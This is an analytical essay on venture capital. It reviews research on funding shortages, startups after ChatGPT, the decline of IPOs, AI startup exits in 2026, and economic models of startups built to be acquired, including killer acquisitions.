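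Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's argument depends on the lower sale price. In their model, a funding shortage reduces what a startup can get from a buyer, so investors who expect a shortage are right to stay away. Each investor also depends on whoever might fund the next round, so the expectation can be self-fulfilling. If a missing round only meant losing some later profits, a rational investor would fund any round worth funding on its merits, and the fear of a shortage would be mistaken.

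Investors could protect the ambitious startup by giving it $20 million at the start. But if the idea fails in the first year, the founders may well spend the other $10 million anyway. With a 50% chance of failure, that costs the investor $5 million on average, which wipes out the expected gain. The same protection for a company with a 10% chance of failure would cost only $1 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, which investors can finance in full upfront because the technology is proven, with a new kind of biofuel plant, which has to pass a pilot test first and return to the market for money at each stage.

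A rich investor doesn't automatically solve the problem, because next year they will face the same choice as everyone else. To solve it, they would need to commit in advance or have enough money to support the startup indefinitely. At a 10% discount rate, funding a startup that needs $10 million a year forever would require $100 million.

The model can explain why founders turn to products that earn revenue quickly when they expect funding to become scarce. It can also explain why a company such as OpenAI, which is years from a profit, raises very large rounds. A larger round lets the company wait longer before it has to raise money again.

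### What investors fund in a downturn

If financing risk matters, experimental startups should suffer most in a downturn. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation*, using 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. Patents from venture-backed startups were unusually influential, with 2.9% of them among the most cited 1%. In recessions, however, these startups applied for fewer patents relative to other companies in the same technical field. The quality of their patents also fell: they received fewer citations, drew on a narrower range of fields and had weaker links to basic science.

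The decline came from early-stage deals, which fell by about 30% in recessions while late-stage deals held up. The same thing happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the weekly number of early-stage deals fell 34% in the four months after March 4, 2020.

Howell and colleagues found surprisingly little difference between industries in how much venture funding fell, and no meaningful link in 2020 between the fall in an industry's share prices and the fall in its venture deals. If the cause had been a lack of good ideas or customers rather than a lack of money, funding should have fallen most in the industries that the recession hurt most. The researchers also found that investors mainly switched to less innovative startups, rather than pushing the companies they already owned to be less ambitious. A revised version of the study, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020),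 traces the effect to early-stage investments in startup hubs, where investors moved towards companies closer to making a profit.

A slump in one field can also spread to others. Howell and colleagues cite research by Townsend on venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology before the dot-com crash. Afterwards these firms were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as biotechnology startups. If AI investments fell sharply, a medical startup whose investors had put a lot of money into AI could lose its funding.

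Patents are a weaker guide to AI software because companies can sell it without patenting it. The study also compares recessions with normal times, but AI funding could collapse while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

### Startups after the release of ChatGPT

AI tools may also change how much money a startup needs. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They used the jobs each startup's employees held just before the release to estimate what share of the work was exposed to generative AI. The average was 31%. They then followed the startups until 2025 and compared more and less exposed ones in the same industry and state. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before the release.

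Employment fell by about 7.5% in a startup whose tasks were all exposed, compared with one with no exposure. For a startup with average exposure, this implies a loss of 2% to 3%. Most of the decline came from people leaving rather than from less hiring, and it fell more heavily on junior staff. Startups whose founders had computer science degrees cut employment the most, by around 19% at full exposure.

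Exposed startups also raised money more easily. At full exposure, the chance of a venture round rose by 21% relative to its earlier average and the chance of a late-stage round by 59%. At average exposure, the increases would be about 7% and 18%. Contributions to software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 64% at full exposure, but the researchers could match only a fifth of the startups to GitHub accounts.

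The evidence on smaller investments comes from a separate sample of 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. Gupta and colleagues compared venture firms that had previously invested in highly exposed markets with those that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed firms' average first investment fell by about 12% relative to the others, and the number of investments rose by about 8%. The total amount invested showed no statistically clear change. This is like a firm putting $4.4 million into each of 21 or 22 startups instead of $5 million into each of 20.

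Gupta and colleagues attribute this to cheaper experimentation. If a small team with AI tools can build and test a product, investors can learn whether customers want it before spending much. In *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (2021), Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf write that cloud computing had a similar effect after 2006 because startups could rent computers as they grew instead of buying them at the start.

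The timing fits this explanation, but enthusiasm for AI could also account for the difference between venture firms. Those that specialized in exposed markets may have become more enthusiastic after ChatGPT and made more investments for that reason alone. The first-round data end before the record investment of 2025 and 2026.

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) also found an increase in new companies. It ranked industries by their exposure to AI, based on the tasks people brought to Anthropic's Claude. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms in the more exposed half of industries rose by about 20% relative to the less exposed half. Gupta and colleagues found an increase of only 6%. The studies define exposure differently, and Bena and colleagues counted new businesses of all kinds, whereas Gupta and colleagues counted startups that might seek venture capital. In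 both studies the new companies were smaller than they would otherwise have been. Bena and colleagues also found new companies spreading to places with little venture capital, which suggests that some founders now need less of it.

### How smaller first rounds and megadeals coexist

The typical first round can shrink even as megadeals take a growing share of the money and raise the average deal size. Suppose investors make 1,000 first investments of $5 million each, or $5 billion in total. The next year they make 1,080 of $4.4 million each, and a single AI lab raises $30 billion. The total rises to about $34.8 billion, 86% of which goes to the lab. The average deal grows to $32 million, although every deal except the lab's is smaller than those of the year before.

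The two kinds of round also fund different things, since training a leading AI model costs far more than building a product on one. The cheaper startups are customers of the expensive ones. Bena and colleagues classified startups as AI-native if their products depend on generative AI. They classified only 1.3% of these as builders of core models or infrastructure, 43.8% as heavily dependent on other companies' models and another 51.0% as dependent on them to some extent.

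Startups that succeed after a small round can also go on to raise a large one, as the increase in late-stage rounds among exposed startups suggests. The split between small and large rounds is older than generative AI. Fortune's *The changing structure of the VC industry* (2014) described a similar split, in which cheap startups raised small sums from early investors and large sums went to winners such as Uber and Airbnb, though this was a commentator's opinion rather than a measurement.

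More first rounds in exposed markets are also compatible with the 23% fall in the number of deals worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Gupta and colleagues measured a difference between groups of investors up to 2024, and the total can still fall if every group makes fewer deals.

### Are investors herding into similar AI products?

Goldfarb and colleagues used herding to explain the "Get Big Fast" strategy of the internet boom, but the presence of many similar startups doesn't prove that investors are copying each other. Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 products, including cars, lasers and penicillin, that companies commercialized before venture capital became an organized industry. Repeatedly, many companies entered with slightly different versions, customers settled on one design, and most of the other companies left, so some duplication is part of finding out what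 people want.

Investors can also have good reasons to follow a crowd. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model, a popular field is safer because the next round is easier to raise. *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2021) models investors who dislike unknown odds. They become more optimistic about each project when they can invest in several uncertain projects at once, so investment comes in waves with high valuations even if investors don't copy each other.

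Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* that between 1975 and 1998, the investors with the most experience in an industry increased their investments most when the stock market favored it. Janeway and colleagues report that these investments did no worse as a result. This is the best evidence on past behavior, and it partly contradicts the idea that venture investors mindlessly copy one another. However, the data end just before the most extreme part of the internet boom, when experience may have been less useful.

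For AI, Bena and colleagues come closest to measuring how similar the products are. Of the startups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8% were AI-native. Among those AI-native companies, 57% had built AI into a product for a particular industry or kind of work. Only 1.2% were "thin wrappers", companies that merely put a new interface on someone else's model, although critics often describe AI startups this way.

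These figures are good evidence that many startups rely on the same few suppliers, but weaker evidence that their products differ. Fifty competing assistants for lawyers would all count among the 57%. The researchers also used AI tools to classify companies from their websites and other online sources, and startups tend to emphasize whatever makes them look original. Only about 44,000 of some 260,000 startups had enough information to be classified, so obscure imitators could easily be missing.

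Investors' own stories are even less reliable, because people remember the winners. In early 1999 internet search already looked crowded, with Yahoo and AltaVista well established. A partner at Bessemer Ventures avoided meeting Google's founders. Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google, and its stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. Another similar product can be an excellent investment, but we can't tell from this story how often that happens.

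Copying would do more damage where a few firms control most of the money. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda were concerned that a small number of investors shape the direction of a large share of venture capital, and that only a narrow range of technologies suits those investors. A direct test of herding would require investors' private assessments of each startup, to see whether they funded AI products they doubted because rivals were funding similar ones. Such records were not available for any of these studies, so herding into similar AI products is plausible but has not been measured.

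## Records of how startups are sold or listed

A startup's sale or listing is usually public knowledge, while its investors' private opinions of it go unrecorded. *No Exit*, by Broughman and colleagues, uses NVCA's yearbooks to chart the exits of venture-backed American companies from 1985 to 2023. In the 1980s and early 1990s, IPOs often made up more than 80% of a year's exits. From 2001 to 2023 they made up less than 20% every year.

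IPOs have held up much better when measured in dollars. In several years after 2000 they produced more than 60% of all exit value, because the companies that list are much larger than the ones that sell. If 90 startups sell for an average of $100 million and ten go public at an average of $1.5 billion, IPOs are only 10% of the exits but 63% of the value ($15 billion out of $24 billion). Founders who exit will probably do so by selling, but a large venture fund still depends on the few companies that list.

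The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. Every IPO has a public price, but the yearbooks give prices for fewer than half of acquisitions. Most of the deals without prices are probably small, since a listed company normally has to disclose a purchase that matters to its shareholders. If another 100 startups in the example had sold for an undisclosed $20 million each, including them would lower the IPOs' share of value from 63% to 58%.

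The counts also depend on how mergers with special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) are classified. A SPAC is a listed shell that raises money to buy a private business, and some startups reach the stock exchange by merging with one. Legally the merger is an acquisition, though the result is much like an IPO. If SPAC mergers counted as IPOs, the IPO share for 2021 would rise from about 12% to 20%. The adjustment is smaller in every other year, so it doesn't change the long decline.

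The number of IPOs varies widely from year to year, even outside recessions. Almost three times as many venture-backed companies went public in 2014 as in 2016. Acquisitions have grown more steadily, from about $74 billion in the 1990s to $445 billion in the 2010s, counting only deals with known prices. A startup that needs to exit in a bad year for IPOs may therefore sell even if its owners would rather list.

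### Why fewer startups go public

The decline in IPOs began in the mid-1990s, though the rush of internet listings at the end of the decade hid it for a while. The best-known explanation, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, therefore cannot account for its start, but it fits the evidence that the decline was concentrated among small companies. The Act requires detailed audits of listed companies' financial controls. One estimate puts the initial cost at $1.5 million to $7.3 million, which is 8% to 37% of a year's sales for a company with $20 million in revenue and less than 1% for one with $1 billion.

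Other explanations concern the people who research and buy small companies' shares. In 2001 American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of larger fractions of a dollar. This reduced brokers' profit on each trade, leaving them less money to research small companies. A legal settlement in 2003 cut that research further by separating it from investment banking. Some mutual funds had already stopped buying small IPOs after Russia's default in 1998. All three changes came after the decline had started, so at most they made it worse.

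Economies of scale fit the timing better. A product that earns $10 million a year for a startup might earn $30 million for an incumbent that already has a sales force and thousands of customers. If investors pay 15 times earnings, the startup is worth $150 million on the stock exchange and up to $450 million to the incumbent, so its owners would normally sell to the incumbent. But an incumbent might also pay extra to remove a competitor, and the exit records don't show which motive was behind a high price.

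Startups also need the stock market less than they used to. Congress and the securities regulator gradually made it easier to raise money privately. In the 2010s, mutual funds, private equity firms and sovereign wealth funds began investing directly in startups. This helps explain why large startups wait to list, but not why small ones sell. Broughman and colleagues accept that several of the explanations may be correct.

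### Did stricter merger enforcement delay exits?

Since 2022 many large startups have neither been sold nor listed, and Broughman and colleagues think stricter merger enforcement is an important reason. American competition authorities challenged three acquisitions of startups between 2012 and 2019, and fourteen between 2020 and 2023. They also made merger reviews slower and more expensive. The researchers blame lawsuits, or the credible threat of them, for the collapse of several deals, including Adobe's plan to buy Figma and Google's 2024 plan to buy the cybersecurity company Wiz for $23 billion.

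*No Exit* argues that many startups that can't sell wait rather than go public, because an IPO may bring a much lower price than a sale. Strict enforcement also makes a listing less valuable, because listed shares are less useful for buying other companies if the authorities may block the purchases. Meanwhile, tender offers and continuation funds give employees and investors some cash.

IPOs had made up less than a fifth of exits for nearly twenty years before antitrust enforcement changed, so enforcement cannot explain their long decline, and the researchers don't claim that it does. The argument about enforcement has to rest on what happened after 2021. Exits of startups worth more than $500 million rose steadily from 2015 to 2021 and then stalled in 2022, the first full year under President Biden's new heads of the two competition authorities.

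The timing fits blocked acquisitions as an explanation, but interest rates also rose and technology shares fell in 2022. IPOs dropped from about 12% of exits in 2021 to about 3% in 2022, falling faster than acquisitions. If blocked acquisitions had been the main problem, acquisitions should have fallen faster, so something else must have hurt the IPO market badly.

Large acquisitions also began to recover while the same antitrust officials were in charge. PitchBook-NVCA (2025) counted 52 acquisitions of $500 million or more in 2021, 15 in 2023 and 26 in 2024. The authorities demanded additional information on about 50 deals a year both in the ten years to 2020 and in the following three years. This was 3.0% of eligible deals in the first period and 1.8% in the second, when companies notified them of many more deals. However, the later officials were more willing to sue, and fear of a lawsuit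 may have discouraged offers.

High valuations from 2021 probably delay exits more than competition authorities do. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) explains that many unicorns raised more private money that year, probably at higher valuations than an exit would have brought, and then struggled to exit. Liquidation preferences may leave their founders very little from a sale at today's lower prices, so the founders have a reason to wait whatever the competition authorities do.

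Wiz better supports the argument that enforcement held back sales. Google returned in 2025, under a new administration, with an offer of $32 billion, and completed the purchase in the first quarter of 2026. Shareholders waited about a year and a half longer and received $9 billion more than Google had first offered. Enforcement probably delayed a few very large sales like this one, while interest rates and old valuations did more to hold back other startups.

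### What buyers paid for AI startups in 2026

By mid-2026 enforcement was becoming lighter, according to Stanford and colleagues, and several buyers were paying enormous prices for young AI companies.

| Startup | Buyer | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, which develops AI models | SpaceX | $250 billion | Completed in the first quarter |
| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool | SpaceX | $60 billion, in shares | Completed in August |
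| World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li | AMD, a chipmaker | $8.2 billion, in shares | Announced |
| OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between AI models | Stripe | About $8 billion, mostly in shares | Confirmed by Stripe in August |

The World Labs price comes from Hornstein's *Oura, World Labs Show Divergence in VC Exits*. Stripe has not disclosed what it is paying for OpenRouter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts the price at more than $8 billion, while *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) puts it at more than $7 billion.

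Newcomer's *The Week In Short* calls the Cursor deal the largest buyout ever of a venture-backed startup, which is true only if one excludes xAI, whose price was four times higher. Excluding xAI makes sense because Elon Musk ran both it and SpaceX, and a merger between two of his companies is poor evidence of what an independent buyer would pay for an AI startup.

OpenRouter's shareholders will receive mostly Stripe shares, which don't trade on any exchange. *No Exit* notes that such deals are uncommon and aren't real exits, because the sellers swap shares in one private company for shares in another. They may have to wait a long time for cash. In June 2026, PitchBook's statistical model put Stripe's chance of going public within a year at 44.5%, but in August Stripe told its investors that it considered private ownership the best structure for now. Stripe has made tender offers to its employees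 before, so the new shareholders might eventually sell some shares that way.

It isn't clear that lighter enforcement led to these purchases. The earlier officials worried most about the largest technology companies buying potential competitors. SpaceX, AMD and Stripe were not their main concern, and the officials might well have allowed some of these deals in 2022. Enthusiasm for AI had also grown, and buyers could pay with their own highly valued shares.

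*Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026), an October newsletter from PitchBook, offers the hypothesis that AI companies exit through acquisitions rather than IPOs. It cites press reports that Nvidia was in talks to buy the AI startup Reflection and that Amazon was in talks to buy another, Decart. These reports are weak evidence because the talks could still end without a sale.

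Earlier data support the hypothesis when measured by the number of companies. Acquisitions made up 70% of venture exits in the third quarter of 2025, according to PitchBook's *2025年第三季度人工智能风险投资趋势* ("AI venture capital trends in the third quarter of 2025"). But that quarter's largest exits were all IPOs. SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025) reports that listings produced more value than acquisitions over the first nine months of the year. AI companies accounted for a record 317 exits and 40% of exit value in that period, although Fortune's *In 2025 so far, 40% of VC exit value stems from AI* (2025) notes that PitchBook defines AI broadly.

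### The large listings of 2026

SpaceX went public in June, valued at $1.7 trillion, and Anthropic followed in November. SpaceX raised $75 billion, more than all American IPOs of the previous two years combined, according to EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026). Together the two companies were worth about $3.5 trillion when they listed, more than ten times the total price of the four purchases in the table. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for an IPO.

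Adding up such exits is misleading, though. xAI is counted twice, once as a $250 billion merger and again as part of SpaceX's value at the IPO. Exit value also means different things for a sale and a listing. When a buyer pays $8 billion for a startup, its shareholders receive cash or shares worth $8 billion. When SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion, it sold new investors shares worth a little over 4% of that, and existing shareholders still had to find buyers for theirs.

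The totals also depend heavily on a few companies. Exits by American startups were worth $347.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and PitchBook and NVCA attribute 81.2% of that to xAI and Wiz. Without the five largest exits, the total would have been 86.6% lower, at about $47 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026).

Few other technology companies have managed to list. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports 15 listings in the first quarter, and NVCA (2026) reports 18 in the third. Most of the year's listings were in health care, according to Emily Zheng, a PitchBook analyst interviewed in Garfinkle's *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (2026). She says that without the giant IPOs, exit value in 2026 is as low as in every other year since the pandemic.

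Companies that listed have had mixed results. By mid-November, CoreWeave's shares had risen about 52% since its IPO, but Figma's had fallen about 42% and those of the AI chipmaker Cerebras about 45%. Falls like these may push other AI companies towards a sale, even if their founders had intended to list.

At the end of September there were 992 American unicorns, worth $5.7 trillion on paper. Only 15 unicorns exited in the third quarter, ten of them below their last private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026). At that rate, the existing unicorns would take more than sixteen years to exit, though some will fail first. Worldwide, 47.6% of unicorns have gone more than two years without a new valuation, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026).

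### Beating's counts of failed and absorbed AI companies

The Beating study of 914 AI companies, which Huxiu published, also tracked what happened to companies that had exited. Its researchers expected large companies to be absorbing a growing share of them, but the figures didn't show this.

| Period of exit | Companies | Share absorbed by another company |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 25 | 60% |
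| 2010–2019 | 35 | 83% |
| 2020–2022 | 31 | 77% |
| 2023 onwards | 97 | 70% |

The samples are too small to show a trend. If the true share had been about 72% throughout, chance alone could easily have produced differences of this size. The earliest group has only 25 companies, so three more acquisitions would have raised its share from 60% to 72%.

Of the 21 generative AI application companies that had exited, 19 had been bought or had made license-and-hire deals. All six exits among laboratories developing the most advanced models were also purchases or license-and-hire deals. Such deals made up a smaller share of exits among computer vision companies (56%) and driverless car companies (64%), and most of the rest closed or went bankrupt.

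Beating seems to leave most listings out of its exit counts, so these figures don't show that AI companies prefer a sale to an IPO. The study tracks the market values of 246 listed companies but counts only 188 exits, of which about 136 were absorptions. It also reports that all six exits among leading laboratories were absorptions, although Anthropic had listed two weeks before publication. The figure of 19 out of 21 for application companies is therefore better evidence that they found a buyer instead of closing than that they chose a sale over a listing.

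The startups' age also affects the result. Most generative AI companies are only a few years old, and a startup can sell within two years but usually takes much longer to go public. Suppose that, of 100 startups founded in 2023, 20 sell within three years, 60 close after five and 20 list after eight. Every exit recorded in 2026 would be a sale, but by 2031 sales would make up only 20% of the outcomes. Beating's figure for application companies could similarly fall as those that haven't found a buyer run out of money or, in a few cases, grow large enough to list.

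### Planned sales, forced sales and rescues

Very different sales each add one to a count of acquisitions. *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups* reports a rumor, which Lessin heard from bankers, that OpenRouter attracted nine potential buyers. If the rumor is right, OpenRouter's owners could choose among several offers and did not need a rescue. In the same year, the software company Bending Spoons bought Airtable, which makes a tool for organizing business data, for $1.28 billion in cash. Investors had valued Airtable at $11.7 billion in 2021.

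Even the price doesn't show whether a sale was a success. Investors who backed Airtable early may have made money at $1.28 billion, while those who invested at the peak had to rely on their liquidation preferences. A buyer can also overpay. Hewlett-Packard bought the British data analysis company Autonomy for about $11 billion in 2011 and wrote off $8.8 billion a year later.

Many acquisitions also don't involve an incumbent buying a possible competitor. Gao (2025), in *US VC-Backed M&A Outlook*, finds that private equity buyouts have overtaken public listings as an exit for venture-backed companies. These buyers often want a small company to add to one they already own. JPMorgan's analysts Candy and Harrison (2026), in *Innovation Economy Update*, count buyouts and reverse mergers together with purchases by operating companies. Their figures for the first half of 2026 also include the Cursor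 deal, which hadn't closed, and leave out the value of any deal without a disclosed price.

Small sales are far more common than the deals that make the news. In the first half of 2026, 421 startups that use Carta's software were acquired, according to Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026). Some founders presumably sold because they had run out of money, while others had a healthy business and liked the offer. To tell them apart, we would need to know how much cash each company had left, how many buyers made offers, and whether its investors were willing to fund another round.

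Exit records also miss some of the ways investors get paid. NVCA reports that sales of existing shares in private companies returned nearly as much money as exits did in 2025. PYMNTS' *AI Startup Investments Outpace VC-Backed Exits* quotes a PitchBook report that called Meta's purchase that year of a large stake in the data company Scale AI "a lucrative exit of sorts for early investors". Scale AI still remained a separate company.

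The largest gap in the records is the lack of information about what founders intended when they chose their product. One founder may spend ten years preparing for an IPO and then accept an unexpected offer. Another may build a product to suit one buyer and go bankrupt when that buyer loses interest. The first appears in the records as an acquisition and the second as a failure, although only the second founder chose a product in order to sell the company.

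## Economic models of startups that expect to be bought

Exit records don't include what founders intended, so economists have used models instead. They assume that founders want as much money as possible and know an incumbent might buy their company, then work out what those founders would build. Such a model can show when the prospect of a sale would change a product, but not how often this happens.

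People use "built to be sold" for three different plans. A founder can threaten an incumbent's profits, make something the incumbent could use in its own business, or assemble a team the incumbent wants to hire. Most of the economic models are about the first plan.

### Why an incumbent may pay a rival to disappear

Two competing companies usually earn less combined than a monopoly would, because competition pushes prices down. An incumbent can therefore afford to pay a new rival more than the rival's business is worth on its own. Rasmusen pointed out in *Entry for Buyout* (1988) that this can attract entrants who could not make a profit by competing.

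In an example from *Entry*, a later textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 1999), an incumbent has a market to itself and an entrant is considering building a factory that costs 300. If the two competed, the entrant would earn 299 after running costs. It would lose 1 overall, so it stays out.

If the two companies compete, they earn 299 each, or 598 together. If the incumbent buys the entrant, it can cut total output from 60 units to 45, raise the price from 40 to 55, and earn 1,424. The purchase therefore raises their combined earnings by 826. If they split the gain equally, the entrant receives 299 plus 413, or 712, for a factory that cost 300.

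The incumbent can't credibly deter the entrant by vowing never to buy it, because once the entrant's factory exists, the incumbent is 413 better off buying it than competing with it. Building a bigger factory of its own doesn't help either, because the entrant could still sell for 712. The threat of a price war, which normally keeps rivals away, raises the price of buying the entrant in this case.

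After the sale, the incumbent owns enough capacity for 60 units but uses only 45, so some of the investment is wasted. Customers still gain in this example, because without the threat of entry the monopoly would have made only 40 units and charged 60. The value customers get beyond what they pay rises from 800 to 1,012.5, while the industry's profit falls from 999 to 824. With other numbers, the waste could exceed the benefit.

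Entering a market in order to be bought works best for a single entrant facing a single incumbent. If many others could enter, buying one startup would not protect the monopoly for long, so the incumbent would offer very little and nobody would want to enter first. Having several incumbents can also discourage the strategy, presumably because each would rather let another pay. Many AI products now require only a small team and someone else's model. If fifty startups can make the same assistant, buying one removes very little competition. The argument fits a startup with something few others could reproduce.

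### Choosing between a threatening project and a harmless one

Rasmusen's entrant has only one product to make. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2021), in *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, gave the startup a choice. It divides a fixed budget between a rival project, which would compete with the incumbent's product, and a non-rival project in a market where it would not face the incumbent. A project that receives a share x of the budget succeeds with probability x ÷ (x + ε), where ε measures how difficult it is. Once both companies know the results, they bargain over a sale:

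price = startup's profit alone + δ × (profit under one owner − startup's profit alone − incumbent's profit alone)

The part in brackets is the gain from merging. The startup's bargaining power, δ, lies between 0 and 1, and at 0.5 the two sides split the gain equally.

Expecting to be bought can change which product a startup builds. Suppose an AI startup can build either an assistant that competes with an incumbent's or scheduling software for hospitals, and either would certainly work. The assistant would earn the startup $30 million and leave the incumbent with $50 million, while a single owner of both assistants would earn $110 million. Merging therefore adds $30 million, and if the two companies split that gain equally, the startup sells for $45 million. The hospital software would earn $40 million whoever owned it, so merging adds nothing and the startup sells for $40 million.

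| | Assistant | Hospital software, worth 40 to the incumbent | Hospital software, worth 70 to the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's profit alone | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Gain from merging | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Sale price | 45 | 40 | 55 |

If the law forbids the sale, the founders build the hospital software, which is worth 40, rather than the assistant, which is worth 30. If the law allows the sale, they build the assistant, even though it is the worse business on its own. They need only enough bargaining power to get more than a third of the gain from the sale, which brings the price above 40.

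Now suppose the incumbent already sells to hospitals and could earn 70 from the hospital scheduling software. The price rises to 55, and the founders switch back to that project. An expected sale therefore favors projects that are worth more to a buyer than to the startup, whether or not they threaten the buyer's business. Dijk and colleagues rule out the hospital case by assuming that the non-rival project is worth the same to any owner.

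Even with that assumption, the prospect of a sale can push the startup in either direction. A startup that fails to build a better assistant may still launch a mediocre one, and the incumbent would pay to remove that product too. The startup therefore compares the gain from merging after a success with the gain from merging after a failure. The table applies formulas from Dijk and colleagues, scaled so that two equally good competitors earn 40 each.

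| Quality of the startup's product | Startup alone | Incumbent alone | One owner | Gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the incumbent's (the project failed) | 40 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| 1.5 times the incumbent's | 160 | 10 | 202.5 | 32.5 |
| 1.95 times the incumbent's | 336.4 | 0.1 | 342.2 | 5.7 |

With a moderate improvement, success raises the gain from 10 to 32.5, so the startup puts more money into the rival project than it would if it couldn't sell. A very large improvement would leave the incumbent with almost no sales, so there would be little competition to remove. The gain then drops to 5.7, and the startup moves money to the non-rival project. In this example, the startup switches when its product is about 1.9 times as good as the incumbent's.

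The switch requires a failed startup to still have a product to launch. If it has none, the incumbent has no reason to buy it, and the prospect of being bought favors the rival project as long as success would leave the incumbent some sales. An earlier version of the study finds that this prospect always favors the rival project when there are several incumbents, or when customers see the two products as substantially different in kind.

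### Why consumers may gain or lose

In the assistant example, a ban on acquisitions doesn't increase competition, because a startup that can't sell itself builds the hospital software instead. People then get the new hospital software but still have the incumbent's old assistant. If acquisitions were allowed, they would get a better assistant, still from a monopoly, and no hospital software.

Suppose the better assistant is worth an extra 20 to its users after they have paid for it. If the hospital software is worth 60 more to hospitals and patients than it costs them, the ban leaves people 40 better off. If the software is priced at nearly its full value, so that they gain only 5, the ban leaves people 15 worse off. The founders make the same choice in both cases because they consider only what they can earn.

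In the full model, the startup splits its budget, so it sometimes produces a rival product. Selling the startup then also deprives customers of lower prices. Dijk and colleagues conclude that customers can gain from allowing acquisitions only if this price effect is small and the startup moves money towards a product whose benefit to customers is large compared with its profit. For example, a startup might be able to almost displace the incumbent but work more on a very useful product in another market because it expects to be bought.

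They therefore recommend judging acquisitions case by case. This would be hard in practice because the authorities see a deal only after the startup has chosen what to build, so they would need to estimate the value of products it might have built under a different rule.

Acquisitions look worse in models where the startup has a narrower choice. In models by Callander and Matouschek and by Gilbert and Katz, summarized by Dijk and colleagues, the startup decides how closely its product should resemble the incumbent's. A closer imitation would compete more fiercely, so the incumbent pays more to remove it. Founders who expect to sell therefore imitate more, and allowing the sale never benefits consumers. Gilbert and Katz find, however, that acquisitions raise total welfare, which also includes profits.

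### When the incumbent prepares to buy

In the models described so far, the incumbent does nothing until the startup has a product. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2025), in *Start-up acquisitions, strategic R&D, and the entrant's and incumbent's direction of innovation*, let the incumbent, like the startup, divide its research budget between the two markets. An incumbent that expects to buy its rival and own the whole market may have more reason to improve its product there. They call this "incumbency for buyout". It reduces what the startup can earn from the rival market, which gives the startup a reason to move its research elsewhere.

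Suppose the incumbent improves its own assistant before the startup chooses a project. The startup's assistant would now earn 20 alone and leave the incumbent with 75, while a single owner of both would earn 120. The gain from merging is 25 and the price is 32.5, so the founders prefer the hospital software, which is worth 40. They would build the assistant only if they could get more than four-fifths of the gain, compared with a third before the incumbent's improvement.

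In a 2023 working paper version, Dijk and colleagues show that the incumbent's response outweighs the startup's wish to build something that will be bought when the startup's bargaining power is below a certain level. A startup with one possible buyer is more likely to be below that level than one with several, such as OpenRouter, which reportedly attracted nine. The earlier result that a sale favors moderately threatening projects can therefore fail if the incumbent anticipates the startup and has time to respond. Allowing acquisitions may still improve both companies' choice of research, and consumers may benefit.

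### Killer acquisitions and the effect of a ban

In Cunningham, Ederer and Ma's theory of killer acquisitions, an incumbent that buys a startup's threatening product has less reason than the startup to finish it, because some of the new product's sales would only replace sales of the incumbent's existing product. The incumbent is more likely to drop the new product when the two products overlap more and when there are fewer other competitors. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5% to 7% of acquisitions in the drug industry are killer acquisitions.

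*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) distinguishes killer acquisitions from what it calls genuine ones, in which the buyer brings the product to market. The buyer does so only if its additional profit would cover the cost of the launch.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from its current product and could earn 110 by also selling a startup's product, which costs 20 to launch. If it bought the startup, it would shelve the product, because launching it would add only 10 in earnings. If the startup launched the product itself, it would earn 35, or 15 after the launch cost, and the incumbent would earn 50. Together they would earn 65, compared with 100 if the incumbent bought the startup and shelved the product. If they split the gain of 35 equally, the startup would sell for 32.5, more than twice what it would earn alone. If the launch cost only 5, the incumbent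 would sell the product after buying the startup.

If the product had cost the startup 20 to develop, customers would not have got it even if acquisitions had been banned. Under a ban, the founders would have expected to earn only 15, so they would not have developed it.

Letina and colleagues extend this argument to a market where the incumbent also does research. In their model, there are many possible approaches to an innovation, some more expensive than others. Only one will work, and nobody knows which, so the chance of success depends on how many different approaches the incumbent and the startup try between them.

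In this model, a ban on acquisitions lowers the startup's reward, so the startup gives up its most expensive approaches. The incumbent can no longer buy a successful startup, so it has more reason to get the innovation first, but only through approaches the startup is also trying, where the incumbent might win the patent instead. This extra research duplicates the startup's work and doesn't make a discovery more likely, so a ban never raises the chance of innovation.

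A ban on acquisitions always lowers the chance of innovation if the incumbent would have shelved the startup's product. If the incumbent would have launched it, the ban sometimes leaves that chance unchanged, because the incumbent already wants to try more approaches than the startup does. The ban then preserves competition without reducing innovation. The case for a ban can therefore be clearer when the buyer would have launched the product than when it would have shelved it.

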